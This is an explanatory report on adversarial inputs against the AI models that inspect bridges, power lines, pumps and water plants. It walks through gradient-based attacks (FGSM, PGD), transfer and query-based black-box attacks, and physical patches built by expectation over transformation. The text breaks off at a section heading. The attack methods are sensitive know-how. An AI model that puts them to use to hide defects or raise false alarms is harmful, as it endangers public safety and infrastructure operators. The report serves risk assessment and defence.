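# Adversarial manipulation of inputs to AI systems in critical infrastructure

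## What AI does in infrastructure operations and what an adversarial input is

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. It may be a photograph of a bridge pier, a recording of the current in a pump motor or a series of readings from a water-quality probe. Such inputs matter for critical infrastructure because operators of bridges, power lines and water plants increasingly use models to do the first sorting of inspection images and sensor signals. Crews then repair what the model flags, and a person may never check the rest.

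In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that infrastructure sectors now rely on AI for their core operations and are taking on risks they do not fully understand. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They write that a model failure at a bank may produce a needless fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility could cut off power or water. The extent of a wrong output's effects depends on what lies between the model and the equipment.

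### Operational technology, and the difference between advice and control

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. It includes building management systems, fire control systems and, most important for this report, industrial control systems. In an industrial control system, sensors measure a process such as pumping or power distribution. Controllers compare the measurement with a set value and move a valve or switch, while operators supervise the process from a screen.

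AI can run at several levels of this arrangement, according to guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote with partners from five other countries. At the bottom, sensors supply the data. One level up, some programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers that control a single machine or line) run light, pre-trained models that look for local anomalies. Above them, models search the supervisory system's data for early signs of equipment trouble, or use the archive of past readings to predict which machine will need maintenance. Large language models mostly run at the top, in the business network, using data that the operator has exported from the plant.

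The agencies also distinguish passive AI from active AI. A passive system makes a recommendation that engineers can put through the same approval process as any other change. An active system influences control directly, and the agencies urge caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice. They advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop.

Active systems already exist. According to Asia Today's *사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…‘AI 정수장’ 물관리 판 바꾼다*, a Korean press report from 2026, the Korea Water Resources Corporation had converted 43 regional waterworks into "AI water plants" by the end of 2025. AI at these plants automatically adjusts chemical dosing and flow as water quality changes, and it flags equipment faults. The corporation places the plants at the first of three levels of autonomy. Asia Today reports that a 2022 strategy set 2030 as the date for full autonomy,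 and that the present aim is to reach the second level by 2030, so the pace is unclear. A false reading at such a plant could change the dose before anyone reviews it, whereas in most of the inspection and monitoring systems described below, a person would have to accept the false reading before it had any effect.

### A drone inspection, from flight plan to repair order

POWER's *77 Miles, One Drone* describes a drone inspection of 77.7 miles of transmission line in Florida in February 2026. The crew spent 21 hours planning the flight. The drone was in the air for less than two and a half hours and collected 140 gigabytes of laser scans and photographs, which took under five more hours to process into an analysis of vegetation clearance.

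*Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a drone is used to inspect a concrete bridge. The drone follows its planned path about five metres from the surface and does not stop at suspicious spots. Successive photographs overlap by about 70 per cent and neighbouring strips by about 50 per cent, so a given spot on the concrete appears in six or seven photographs. One pixel covers 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. The photographs go to a workstation on the ground, where software cuts them into small patches and a model labels each patch "crack" or "non-crack". The software maps the patches labelled "crack" back to their place on the full photograph for an inspector to review, and discards the others or gives them a lower priority. If the model labels a crack "non-crack", the inspector may never see it unless the model detects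 it in another of the overlapping photographs.

Labelling a whole image or patch in this way is classification. In object detection, the model draws a box around each item of interest and names it. Segmentation marks the individual pixels that belong to a crack or a component. Real pipelines chain these tasks. *Deep Learning in Automated Power Line Inspection* (Faisal, Mecheter and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline in which one model finds the insulators and other components in the picture, a second classifies each as good or faulty, and an estimate of severity helps the operator decide what to repair first. If the first model misses an insulator, the second will not classify it.

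A classifier gives each image patch a score, and someone must choose an alarm threshold, the score at which a patch is reported to the inspector as cracked. A lower threshold catches more cracks but also sends the inspector more pictures of sound concrete. A real defect that the model misses is called a false negative, and a reported defect that does not exist is called a false positive. Engineers track false negatives with recall, the share of real defects that the model finds, and false positives with precision, the share of reported defects that are real.

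Li and colleagues tested crack-detection models on a public collection of bridge-deck photographs. Their final model reached an accuracy of 93 per cent, but labelling every patch "non-crack" would have scored 85 per cent. Its recall was 0.68 and its precision 0.83. Those rates correspond to roughly 304 cracked patches, of which the model found 207 and missed 97, plus 41 sound patches that it flagged by mistake. Another version had a higher recall, 0.75, but a lower precision, 0.73. The team preferred the final model for deployment because fewer false alarms mean less checking by hand.

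The rarity of defects explains the pressure to reduce alarms. Cracked patches made up about 15 per cent of that collection. On a bridge where they make up 1 per cent, the same error rates would produce about 68 correct flags and 233 false ones in every 10,000 patches, so about three in four flags would send the inspector to uncracked concrete. This is why CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of real faults.

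Where the model runs also affects what a person can check later. *From Pixels to Semantics* (Farahani, Hossein Motlagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an older design in which the drone sends every image to a server, and a newer one in which a lightweight detector on board picks out regions of interest and typically transmits only those. The newer design saves bandwidth, but if nobody stores the remaining frames, there will be no image of a defect the detector missed. The team also tested a small vision-language model that describes a component's condition. On drone-class hardware, it took about 2.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.14 for the detector, and the team concluded that the detector should choose which images the slower model describes. The slower model would then also miss any defect that the detector misses.

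Utilities and road authorities already work this way, or close to it. TechTarget's *AI drones undertake high-risk jobs along the supply chain* mentions more than 40 deployments of autonomous drones for bridge inspection in Ohio. CBS News' *ComEd's pilot program uses drones, AI to search for damaged power poles* (2026) describes a pilot that the Illinois utility ComEd launched in 2025. ComEd's periodic inspections check its 1.3 million wooden poles at the ground line, but most of the equipment hangs at the top, so the utility photographs pole tops by drone and uses a vision model to evaluate them and guide replacement. In Seoul, inspectors strike the underside of a bridge deck from the ground, and a model estimates from the sound whether the concrete is about to break loose. The result agreed with a conventional inspection at 106 of 107 points on two bridges, according to The Korea Times'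 *Seoul turns to AI to spot falling concrete risks on bridges, overpasses* (2026).

Most of these performance figures come from the operators or their suppliers, and they generally measure agreement with human inspectors. ComEd's *Driving Innovation* reports 86 per cent agreement with expert judgement. The company also sent six retired poles to a laboratory for sectioning, which tests the verdict against the actual condition of the wood. The mapping company Esri writes that AI found every thermal anomaly that Dominion Energy's staff had identified by hand on 2,911 poles, but this does not show how many false alarms it raised. None of these figures measures performance when someone is trying to cause an error.

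### A plant monitor, from sensor to alarm

Pump monitoring works in a similar way, but without a camera. The Construction Index's *Samotics signs asset monitoring deal with Southern Water* describes a system for which Southern Water, an English utility, signed a six-year agreement in September 2025. The system continuously measures a pump's current and voltage. A model looks for deviations from normal operation and classifies them by type of fault, such as a worn bearing, a misaligned part or a blockage. Alerts appear on a dashboard, and staff send crews to the highest-priority sites. In a one-year trial the system detected 63 equipment failures, and it now covers 1,458 assets at around 600 sites. The manufacturer claims 97 per cent accuracy with fewer than 1 per cent false positives, but those figures are for the model combined with human validation, so the model's own error rate could be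 higher.

Other monitors are anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm when an input departs from them, rather than choosing from a list of faults. Cognizant's *Transforming River water quality monitoring in the UK* describes one for probes that record acidity, dissolved oxygen, ammonia and other quantities every 15 to 60 minutes. The software first subtracts long-term trends and daily or seasonal cycles, because a harmless cycle can mask a pollution event. An algorithm then finds unusual readings in the remaining data, considering several quantities at once, and a last step groups them into events with similar signatures. The detector needs no labelled examples of pollution, but it cannot determine by itself whether an odd reading comes from a spill, a dirty probe or deliberate manipulation.

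CISA and ASD's ACSC outline a predictive-maintenance monitor whose model can read OT data but cannot write to the control system. A simple statistical check looks for outliers in the model's predictions, and a log records its inputs and outputs. If an attacker deceives such a model, the damage happens when people act on its advice.

### What counts as an adversarial input, and what does not

An attacker can alter an input to cause either of two errors. A hiding attack makes the model miss a real defect or fault, a false negative. In the bridge workflow above, the cracked patch would be discarded. A false-alarm attack makes the model report a defect or fault that does not exist, which sends an inspector or repair crew out unnecessarily. Both are evasion attacks, the term NIST, the US standards institute, uses for attacks on a model in use through altered inputs.

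The bridge model missed the 97 cracks through ordinary error, without any attack, and any estimate of how many errors an attack adds has to start from that baseline. Accuracy also falls because of drift, which occurs when a plant changes its process and the new data no longer resemble the training data.

Bad weather is closer to an adversarial input, because it does alter the input. Li and colleagues list motion blur, poor focus, fog, dust, shadows, oblique angles and low light as typical of drone photographs, and they simulated these at random during training. Recall rose from 0.64 to 0.75 when they added this step alone. But fog does not depend on the model, whereas an attacker can try changes and keep the one that flips the model's answer. A model's tolerance of fog is therefore weak evidence of its tolerance of an attack.

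Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the model's training data so that the finished model makes errors on unaltered inputs. An intruder who steals an operator's password can bypass the model altogether and open a valve directly. The intruder might also use the password to change sensor readings on their way to a model. The break-in is then conventional, but the altered readings are an adversarial input.

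Replacing today's photographs with last year's is another borderline case. It alters the input, but it would fool a human inspector as readily as a model. The problem specific to trained models is that a change too slight to affect a person's judgement can alter the model's output. An operator who sees only the wrong output usually needs the stored input to tell which of these causes produced it.

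### The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits

Security engineers describe an assumed attacker in a threat model. A threat model for altered inputs has four parts. An experimental result means little unless they are specified.

An attacker may want to hide a defect or raise a false alarm, on one chosen asset or on as many as possible. A contractor, for example, might want one bad weld to pass inspection. Someone who wants a utility's staff to stop trusting their alarms needs many errors, but it matters little which assets they affect.

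Attackers' knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and its learned numerical weights. A black-box attacker knows neither and may at most observe the model's answers, whether as full scores, as "crack" or "non-crack" labels, or only indirectly, when a repair crew arrives. Even for a utility's private system, an attacker may gain some white-box knowledge, because developers often build on public parts. The bridge model above started from a freely available network and learned from a public set of photographs, and its developers promise to release their code. An outsider could partly reproduce the model, though not its exact weights.

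Access means where the attacker can alter the input. Anyone with a ladder can reach the underside of a road bridge and place a printed or displayed pattern there that is meant to mislead a vision model. Such a pattern is called an adversarial patch. To change the image file after the photograph is taken, an attacker must get into the drone, the radio link or the workstation. An attacker targeting the pump can tamper with the machine, the sensor and its wiring, or the network that carries the readings.

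The last part is the limit on the change. A perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker is assumed to make, under a stated measure of size, such as how far each pixel's brightness may move. Physical attacks face further limits, because a pattern on concrete has to work from five metres away, in unpredictable light and in several overlapping pictures. Altered pump readings have to remain plausible for a pump. An experiment that gives a white-box attacker direct access to the image file measures how badly the model can fail, but it is much weaker evidence of what an outsider could achieve with a sticker.

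## How a small perturbation changes a defect detector's answer

### A defect score made of weighted pixels

A crack detector can be as simple as a weighted sum of pixel values, and a model that simple already shows how an adversarial input works. Suppose it examines a grey patch of concrete 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high. Each of the 10,000 pixels has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model multiplies each brightness by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the products and adds a constant:

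s = w·x + b

Here x is the list of brightness values, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. If the score s is above zero, the model reports a crack.

Now let an attacker change every pixel by at most a small amount ε. To hide a crack, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one, so that every change lowers the score. The total fall is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (the weights with their minus signs removed):

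fall in s = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀₀₀|)

If every weight has a size of 0.002, the absolute weights sum to 20. An 8-bit image divides the range from black to white into 255 steps, so changing each pixel by up to four steps gives ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157. The score can then fall by about 0.31. A crack that scored +0.20 would drop to −0.11 and be labeled "non-crack", though three steps would be enough to change the label.

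Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes four steps brighter or darker, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift is ε × 0.002 × √10,000, or about 0.003, a hundredth of the attacker's shift, so the crack's score stays at about +0.20.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and noted that the attack's effect grows with the number of pixels. With four times as many pixels and weights of the same size, the attacker moves the score four times as far, while random noise moves it only twice as far. The effect is weaker if training produces smaller weights for larger images. They tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the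 full brightness range, so the change was clearly visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

To cause a false alarm, the attacker reverses every change. Sound concrete that scored −0.20 then scores +0.11, and the model reports a crack. Because the attack works in both directions, an operator can gain only so much by moving the alarm threshold. Lowering it from zero to −0.15 would catch the attacked crack, which scores −0.11, but the attacker could then raise false alarms on sound patches that scored as low as −0.46, rather than −0.31.

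### From weights to gradients

A neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums with a non-linear operation between them, so it has no single list of weights from pixels to score. But for any particular image, software can calculate a slope for each pixel, which is how much the output would change relative to a very small change in that pixel. The list of these slopes, called the gradient, takes the place of w. Developers already use backpropagation to calculate gradients when they train the network, and the same procedure can calculate the slopes for the pixels.

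Attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. Goodfellow's team proposed the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once, by the full budget, in the direction that increases the loss:

altered x = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

This is exactly the attack on the concrete patch when the score is linear, but it is an approximation for a network, whose slopes change with the image. In 2014 it still made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in those wrong answers. An operator who sends only low-confidence images to a human reviewer would therefore miss most errors of this kind.

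Projected gradient descent replaces the single large step with many small ones. After each step the attacker recalculates the gradient and resets any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared the methods on a network hardened by training on attacked images. The network sorted small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories, and it labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. Within the same budget, the one-step attack reduced this to 56.1 per cent and the strongest repeated-step attack reduced it to 45.8 per cent.

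Mądry's team also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the resulting losses were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes this method as the standard attack for evaluating defences.

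Such a test measures a model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack within a stated perturbation budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain why any measured value is an upper bound. An image counts as robustly classified only if no permitted change produces a wrong answer, and nobody can try every permitted change. Testers instead run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly, so a better attack can only lower the figure. A supplier who had tested Mądry's network with only the one-step method would have overstated its robust accuracy by ten percentage points.

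Networks that have not been hardened against attack can fail almost completely, including those that classify aerial images. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) tested a range of ordinary aerial scene classifiers against white-box attacks. Under AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, the best classifier scored below 0.05 per cent. The benchmark also gives direct evidence that a network's tolerance of bad weather predicts little about its resistance to attacks. The network that ranked first in simulated fog, rain and snow was not among the top five under projected gradient descent.

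### What the budget measures

The budget of four brightness steps per pixel is an L-infinity budget, which limits the largest change to any single value. An L2 budget limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In the example, the attack has an L-infinity size of 0.0157 and an L2 size of 1.57. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.57 could also turn two pixels from black to white and leave the rest of the patch unchanged, which would exceed the L-infinity budget.

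The best attack depends on how the perturbation's size is measured. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker changes every pixel by the full amount, however small its weight, while under an L2 budget the attacker concentrates the change where the gradient is largest. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an L2 version of the one-step method, which scales the gradient to the permitted length instead of keeping only its signs.

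Experiments also differ in what they hold fixed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples", searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and reported the size of that change. For several digit classifiers, a root-mean-square change of about 6 per cent of the brightness range reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. Goodfellow's and Mądry's teams instead fixed a perturbation budget and reported an error rate, so their figures cannot be compared with Szegedy's without conversion.

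Neither measure corresponds well to what a person notices. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 change that no inspector would notice. At the other extreme, Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn the whole image a uniform grey, which no person could classify. The measures suit attacks that edit the image file, but they fit a printed patch badly because it changes a small area by a large amount.

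### Hiding attacks and false alarms in four kinds of model

The quantity an attacker tries to raise or lower depends on the model's output. The simplest case is a classifier that labels concrete patches "crack" or "non-crack", because the only wrong answer for a cracked patch is "non-crack". With more labels, the attacker must choose between an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, and a targeted attack, which aims for a particular one. On a pump monitor, an untargeted attack might change "worn bearing" to "blockage", and a crew would still visit the pump. To hide the fault, the attacker has to steer the model to "normal".

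False alarms from a classifier can be easier to cause, since the input need not look like anything. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a digit classifier, and for 98 per cent of the images it gave some digit a probability above one half. Of these wrong answers, 45 per cent were 5s and none were 8s, so an attacker who wants a particular false label may still need the gradient. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, noise alone was never classified as "airplane", but noise plus a single gradient step towards that label succeeded in about a quarter of attempts.

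An object detector gives an attacker more outputs to manipulate. For each candidate box, it produces coordinates, scores for the possible labels and usually an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) distinguishes three attack goals. Object vanishing is a hiding attack that removes detections, while object fabrication is a false-alarm attack that creates detections of things that are not there. Mislabelling leaves the boxes in place but changes their labels. On a power line, it could hide a defect by labelling a broken insulator "intact" or cause a false alarm by labelling an intact one "broken".

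*TOG* (2020) shows all three attacks on a photograph of a person riding a bicycle. The vanishing attack made the detector find no objects. The fabrication attack filled the picture with high-confidence boxes. The mislabelling attack made the detector label both the person and the bicycle "bus", with at least 95 per cent confidence. A universal perturbation, prepared in advance without reference to this photograph, also made the detector miss both objects. Such a perturbation matters for inspection because an attacker can rarely know beforehand exactly what frame a drone will record.

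*Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) explains that a mislabelling attack raises the score of a wrong label on an object the detector has already found. It therefore cannot create a false alarm in an empty scene, where the attacker must first make the detector report an object. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) measures the success of vanishing attacks by the false-negative rate and of fabrication attacks by the false-positive rate. It also reports one definition under which a vanishing attack succeeds only if it suppresses every box in the image. That is stricter than an attacker on a utility needs, since the attacker may only want to hide one cracked insulator among twenty.

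An attacker targeting a segmentation model adds up the loss over many pixel labels. To hide a crack completely, the attack has to make the model label all of the crack's pixels as background, but changing only some of the labels may be enough. If the operator's software compares the crack's measured length or width with a repair limit, an attack that breaks the marked crack into short pieces could bring the measurement under the limit while the marked image still looks roughly right. A false-alarm attack makes the model label background pixels as crack, and these pixels have to form a connected shape if later software discards isolated specks.

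An anomaly detector calculates how far an input lies from normal data, and the attacker uses the gradient of that distance to decide how to change the input. To hide a fault, the attacker moves the readings back towards the normal pattern while the fault continues. False alarms should in principle be easier to cause, because the readings can move in any direction away from normal, although an attacker hiding a fault can stop as soon as the distance is just below the alarm threshold.

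### Why attacks transfer, and how attackers manage without gradients

All these methods assume a white-box attacker, who has the model and can therefore calculate its gradients. Keeping the model secret offers only limited protection, because an input built to fool one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues measured how often images altered to fool one network also fool another. They divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Altered images that fooled one network every time caused 26 per cent errors in a differently built network trained on the same half, and 6 per cent in a network trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same strength caused 2 to 3 per cent. When the team enlarged the changes from about 6 to 10 per cent of the brightness range, the errors rose to 98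 and 43 per cent, while noise of that strength still caused fewer than 3 per cent. An attacker without access to the model can therefore partly compensate with a larger perturbation, although it will be more visible.

The linear picture suggests why an image altered to fool one model can also fool another. Two models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, and the alteration fools the second model if it runs even roughly in a direction that raises that model's loss. Goodfellow's team found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time.

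Attacks transfer less well between models that differ more. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues normally had 87.3 per cent accuracy. This fell to 45.8 per cent when the attacker used the network's own gradients, to 64.2 per cent when the attacker used an independently trained copy with the same hardening, and to 86.0 per cent when the copy had undergone only ordinary training. Secrecy protected that network well against an attacker who did not know how its developers had hardened it. It gives ordinary networks less protection because they resemble each other more.

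Mei and colleagues describe two routes for black-box attackers, one of which is to build a substitute model, attack it using its gradients, and rely on the attack also working on the target. The materials for building a substitute for the bridge classifier in the previous section are public. Nobody can infer from the digit experiments how often an attack would carry over to that classifier, but trying one would take little effort.

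The other route is to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. If the model returns a numerical score, the attacker can alter the input slightly, submit it and see how much the score moves. Testing one pixel at a time on the 10,000-pixel patch would take about 10,000 queries for a single gradient, so practical methods change many pixels together, which takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate. If the model returns only "crack" or "non-crack", each query reveals less and the search takes longer. An outsider who learns the result only when a repair crew arrives weeks later can hardly use queries at all and has to depend on transfer. Operators lose this protection if they expose a scoring interface to contractors or the public.

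### Competing explanations of the weakness

Researchers agree on how to find adversarial inputs but not on why networks are vulnerable to so many of them. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the field has no accepted explanation. The question matters in practice because the answer affects whether better training can remove the weakness, and with what trade-offs.

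Szegedy's team suggested in 2013 that adversarial inputs lie in pockets scattered so finely that there is one near every image, but so rare that a test set almost never contains one. Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, rejected this a year later. They argued that such fine pockets would not explain why separately trained models are often fooled by the same inputs. They also moved images along the gradient direction and found that the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of distances. They concluded that networks are vulnerable because their behavior is too similar to that of the linear score above.

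The linear account predicts attacks well, but it is not accurate in detail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where a network's output bends as an image changes. The output bent between an image and its altered version, where the linear account predicts a straight line, and it bent more often in the attack direction than in random directions. Mądry's team had already found successful perturbations that ran against the original gradient. The weighted sum therefore helps explain why many tiny changes add up, but it is a poor guide to the full range of attacks possible when larger changes are allowed.

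Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies in the data. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything predictive, so the network uses these "non-robust features" along with the shapes that people recognise. In a crack detector, such a feature might be a slight difference in texture that accompanies cracks in the training photographs.

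In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a wrong label, and then adopted that label as the official one. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a fresh network on this collection and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10 per cent and normal training gave 95.3 per cent. The network scored 63.3 per cent when they had chosen the wrong labels at random. It still scored 43.7 per cent when they had consistently replaced each category with another, so that the visible shapes pointed to the wrong answer, and it could only have learned to do this from the faint patterns.

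The result shows that non-robust features exist and that networks can use them, but not that every attack depends on them. Ilyas's team acknowledge a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial inputs from which a new network learns nothing useful. Their account does explain why attacks transfer between networks. The faint patterns belong to the data, so different networks find the same ones. Attacks also transferred most often to the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled collection.

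More recent work links this vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by letting the features overlap. Normal inputs activate few features at once, so the overlap causes little trouble. But an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their overlaps add up in one place, much as the 10,000 small pixel changes add up in the linear score. Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of overlap in small artificial networks and found that more overlap generally made them more vulnerable. In a real image network, they could test only the reverse, whether hardening the network against attack reduces overlap, and they could measure overlap only indirectly. The hardened networks appeared to have less of it.

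Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the known overlaps between features in artificial networks to predict which perturbations would fool them. Their predictions closely matched the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. As the overlaps in two such networks became more alike, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5 to 98 per cent. The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary, so the other accounts could also be correct.

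Salvatore and colleagues examined the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one category and counted the directions in which that set extends. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of a category vary in roughly 10 to 20. A set that fills almost the whole space of images passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets had higher robust accuracy, but this is a correlation, and the smaller sets could be either a cause or a result of robustness. Even the most robust networks had sets far larger than those of natural images.

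These accounts can all be partly true. Most of them trace the weakness to ordinary, successful training, so patching one faulty model is unlikely to cure it. They don't settle how much accuracy a remedy would sacrifice. If a network gains accuracy from fragile patterns, forcing it to ignore them may lower its score on normal images, and Gorton and Lewis expect a similar loss if a network has to give up overlapping features. Yet Ilyas and colleagues also constructed a simple problem for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, though ordinary training found an accurate but fragile one instead.

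## How altered images reach drone inspection, and what the tests found

An attacker who has calculated a perturbation must still get it into the photograph that the inspection model processes. The attacker can place a pattern in the scene, disturb the camera or its stabiliser, change the picture on the radio link, or edit the stored file. Changes made later in this sequence usually require more access, since anyone can walk up to a bridge pier but few people can log in to the inspection workstation. They also give the attacker finer control. Distance, angle and light distort how a pattern on concrete appears in the photograph, whereas an edited file reaches the model almost exactly as the attacker left it.

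### Attacks on bridge inspection itself

Raja, Njilla and Yuan attacked bridge inspection by drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), in *Blur the Eyes of UAV: Effective Attacks on UAV-based Infrastructure Inspection* (2021). The paper's public repository record contains no abstract or results. They published a second paper in 2022. Raja's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Secure integration of AI and UAVs for robust UAV operations*, uses infrastructure inspection as a case study.

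According to the abstract, Raja traced how data from a drone's main sensors pass through its AI software, looked for weak points and built attacks that exploit them. Raja then considered a defence called adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images. The abstract describes the attacks as effective, but it names no data set or model. It gives no accuracy figures from before the attack, after it or with the defence in place, and it does not specify whether the attacker changed an image file or something in front of the camera.

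Without those details, especially the miss rate before the attack, nobody can tell how serious the result is for an operator. Researchers who cite the bridge work say it shows that adversarial training can reduce the misclassification of risky areas. That is encouraging, but the defence also has to hold against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of it. The dissertation is open access, and an operator who wants figures should take them from its full text, not from later papers that cite it.

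The group has continued this work. In a seminar at Purdue University, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled UAV*, Raja (2024) again used drone inspection as a case study, along with the anomaly detectors that monitor the drone itself. Yuan has worked on trackers, the models that keep a camera on a moving object. Perturbations too faint for a person to notice can severely reduce a tracker's accuracy, so *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks*, which Yuan co-wrote with Jia, Li and colleagues, proposes a defence that operators can add to an existing drone tracker.

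The best-documented physical experiments tested attacks on vehicle detectors and trackers, so they are indirect evidence about crack or insulator inspection. They show that a pattern or a sound can change a network's output through a real camera. They do not measure how often this would happen with a crack, which may be a few pixels wide and has no fixed outline, or with a drone that takes overlapping still photographs from a few metres away. The evidence probably applies better to insulators on power lines than to cracks in concrete, because an insulator, like a vehicle, is a compact object with a regular shape.

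### Patterns placed in the scene

An attacker who alters the scene itself needs no access to the operator's equipment. Most research on adversarial patches for drones concerns detectors that identify objects from above. A usable patch takes much more effort to make for a drone than for a fixed camera, because the drone views it from a wider range of distances and angles and in more varied light. In 2023 most designs still assumed a white-box attacker and worked against only a single network, and researchers had reported few patches that transferred to another. Other designers have since developed textures that keep more of their detail under motion blur and methods that preserve more of the pattern when it is printed and photographed.

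Models on drones may be easier to attack than those in data centres. Chen and Chu (2024) note that aerial detection relies on lightweight models because drones cannot carry much computing hardware, and they consider these models more vulnerable to attack. The bridge workflow described earlier does not have this hardware limit because its classifier runs on a workstation on the ground, but its designers still chose a lightweight network.

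The standard method for making a pattern survive a change of view is expectation over transformation. The attacker does not fit the pattern to one photograph. Instead, software simulates many views of it (from nearer and farther away, at a tilt, in shade, out of focus) and adjusts the pattern until it does well on average:

choose the pattern p that maximises the average, over all t, of loss(t(scene with p))

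Here t is one simulated change of view, and the loss is the same measure of error as before. Suppose a detector reports a damaged insulator because its score is 0.25 above the alarm threshold. A pattern fitted to the frontal view lowers the score by 0.5 from the front, by 0.1 from the side and not at all in shade, so it hides the damage in one view out of three. A pattern fitted to all three views might lower the score by 0.3 in each, which is a smaller drop from the front but enough to hide the damage in all three.

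The best-known object made this way is a 3D-printed turtle from 2018. As RAND recounts, Athalye and colleagues gave it a surface pattern that caused a vision model to classify it as a rifle. Such a pattern can fail from some viewpoints even when the average is high, and the attacker has to guess the range of views in advance. A drone that approaches from an unexpected side, or in rain, may photograph a view the attacker did not prepare for.

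The detail a camera records from a printed pattern depends on how much surface each pixel covers. In the bridge workflow, a pixel covers 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres from five metres away, so a sheet of A4 paper would be between 1,050 and 2,100 pixels wide in the photograph. In a high-altitude survey, where a pixel might cover 5 centimetres, the same sheet would be about four pixels wide and could carry hardly any pattern. Close-range inspection therefore has very little of the protection that distance gives many aerial systems against small printed patches.

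A stronger obstacle is that the bridge software classifies each square tile of a photograph separately, so a pattern in one tile cannot affect the result for its neighbour. If a tile is 256 pixels wide, it covers 2.6 to 5.1 centimetres of concrete. To hide a crack one metre long, an attacker would need to place a pattern in each of 20 to 40 tiles. An attacker with enough time to do that could more easily fill the crack with mortar and paint over it, which would also deceive a human inspector.

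A pattern beside an insulator can influence the box that an object detector draws around the insulator, because the detector processes a large area of the image at once. The attacker's difficulty on a power line is reaching the insulators, which hang high above the ground next to live conductors. An attacker who can reach them safely can also damage them.

Overlapping photographs make a hiding attack harder still, because each spot appears in at least six pictures and the pattern has to work in all of them. If the results in different photographs were independent, a pattern with a 50% chance of working in each one would hide the crack in all six only once in 64 attempts, and a pattern with a 90% chance would do so about half the time. The attacker's real odds are probably better, because neighbouring photographs are similar and the pattern would tend to work or fail in all of them together.

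The same arithmetic helps an attacker who wants to cause false alarms, because one wrong answer is enough. A pattern that works half the time would raise at least one alarm in 63 of 64 cases. An operator who has an inspector check every spot flagged in any photograph is therefore better protected against hidden defects but easier to swamp with false alarms.

### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

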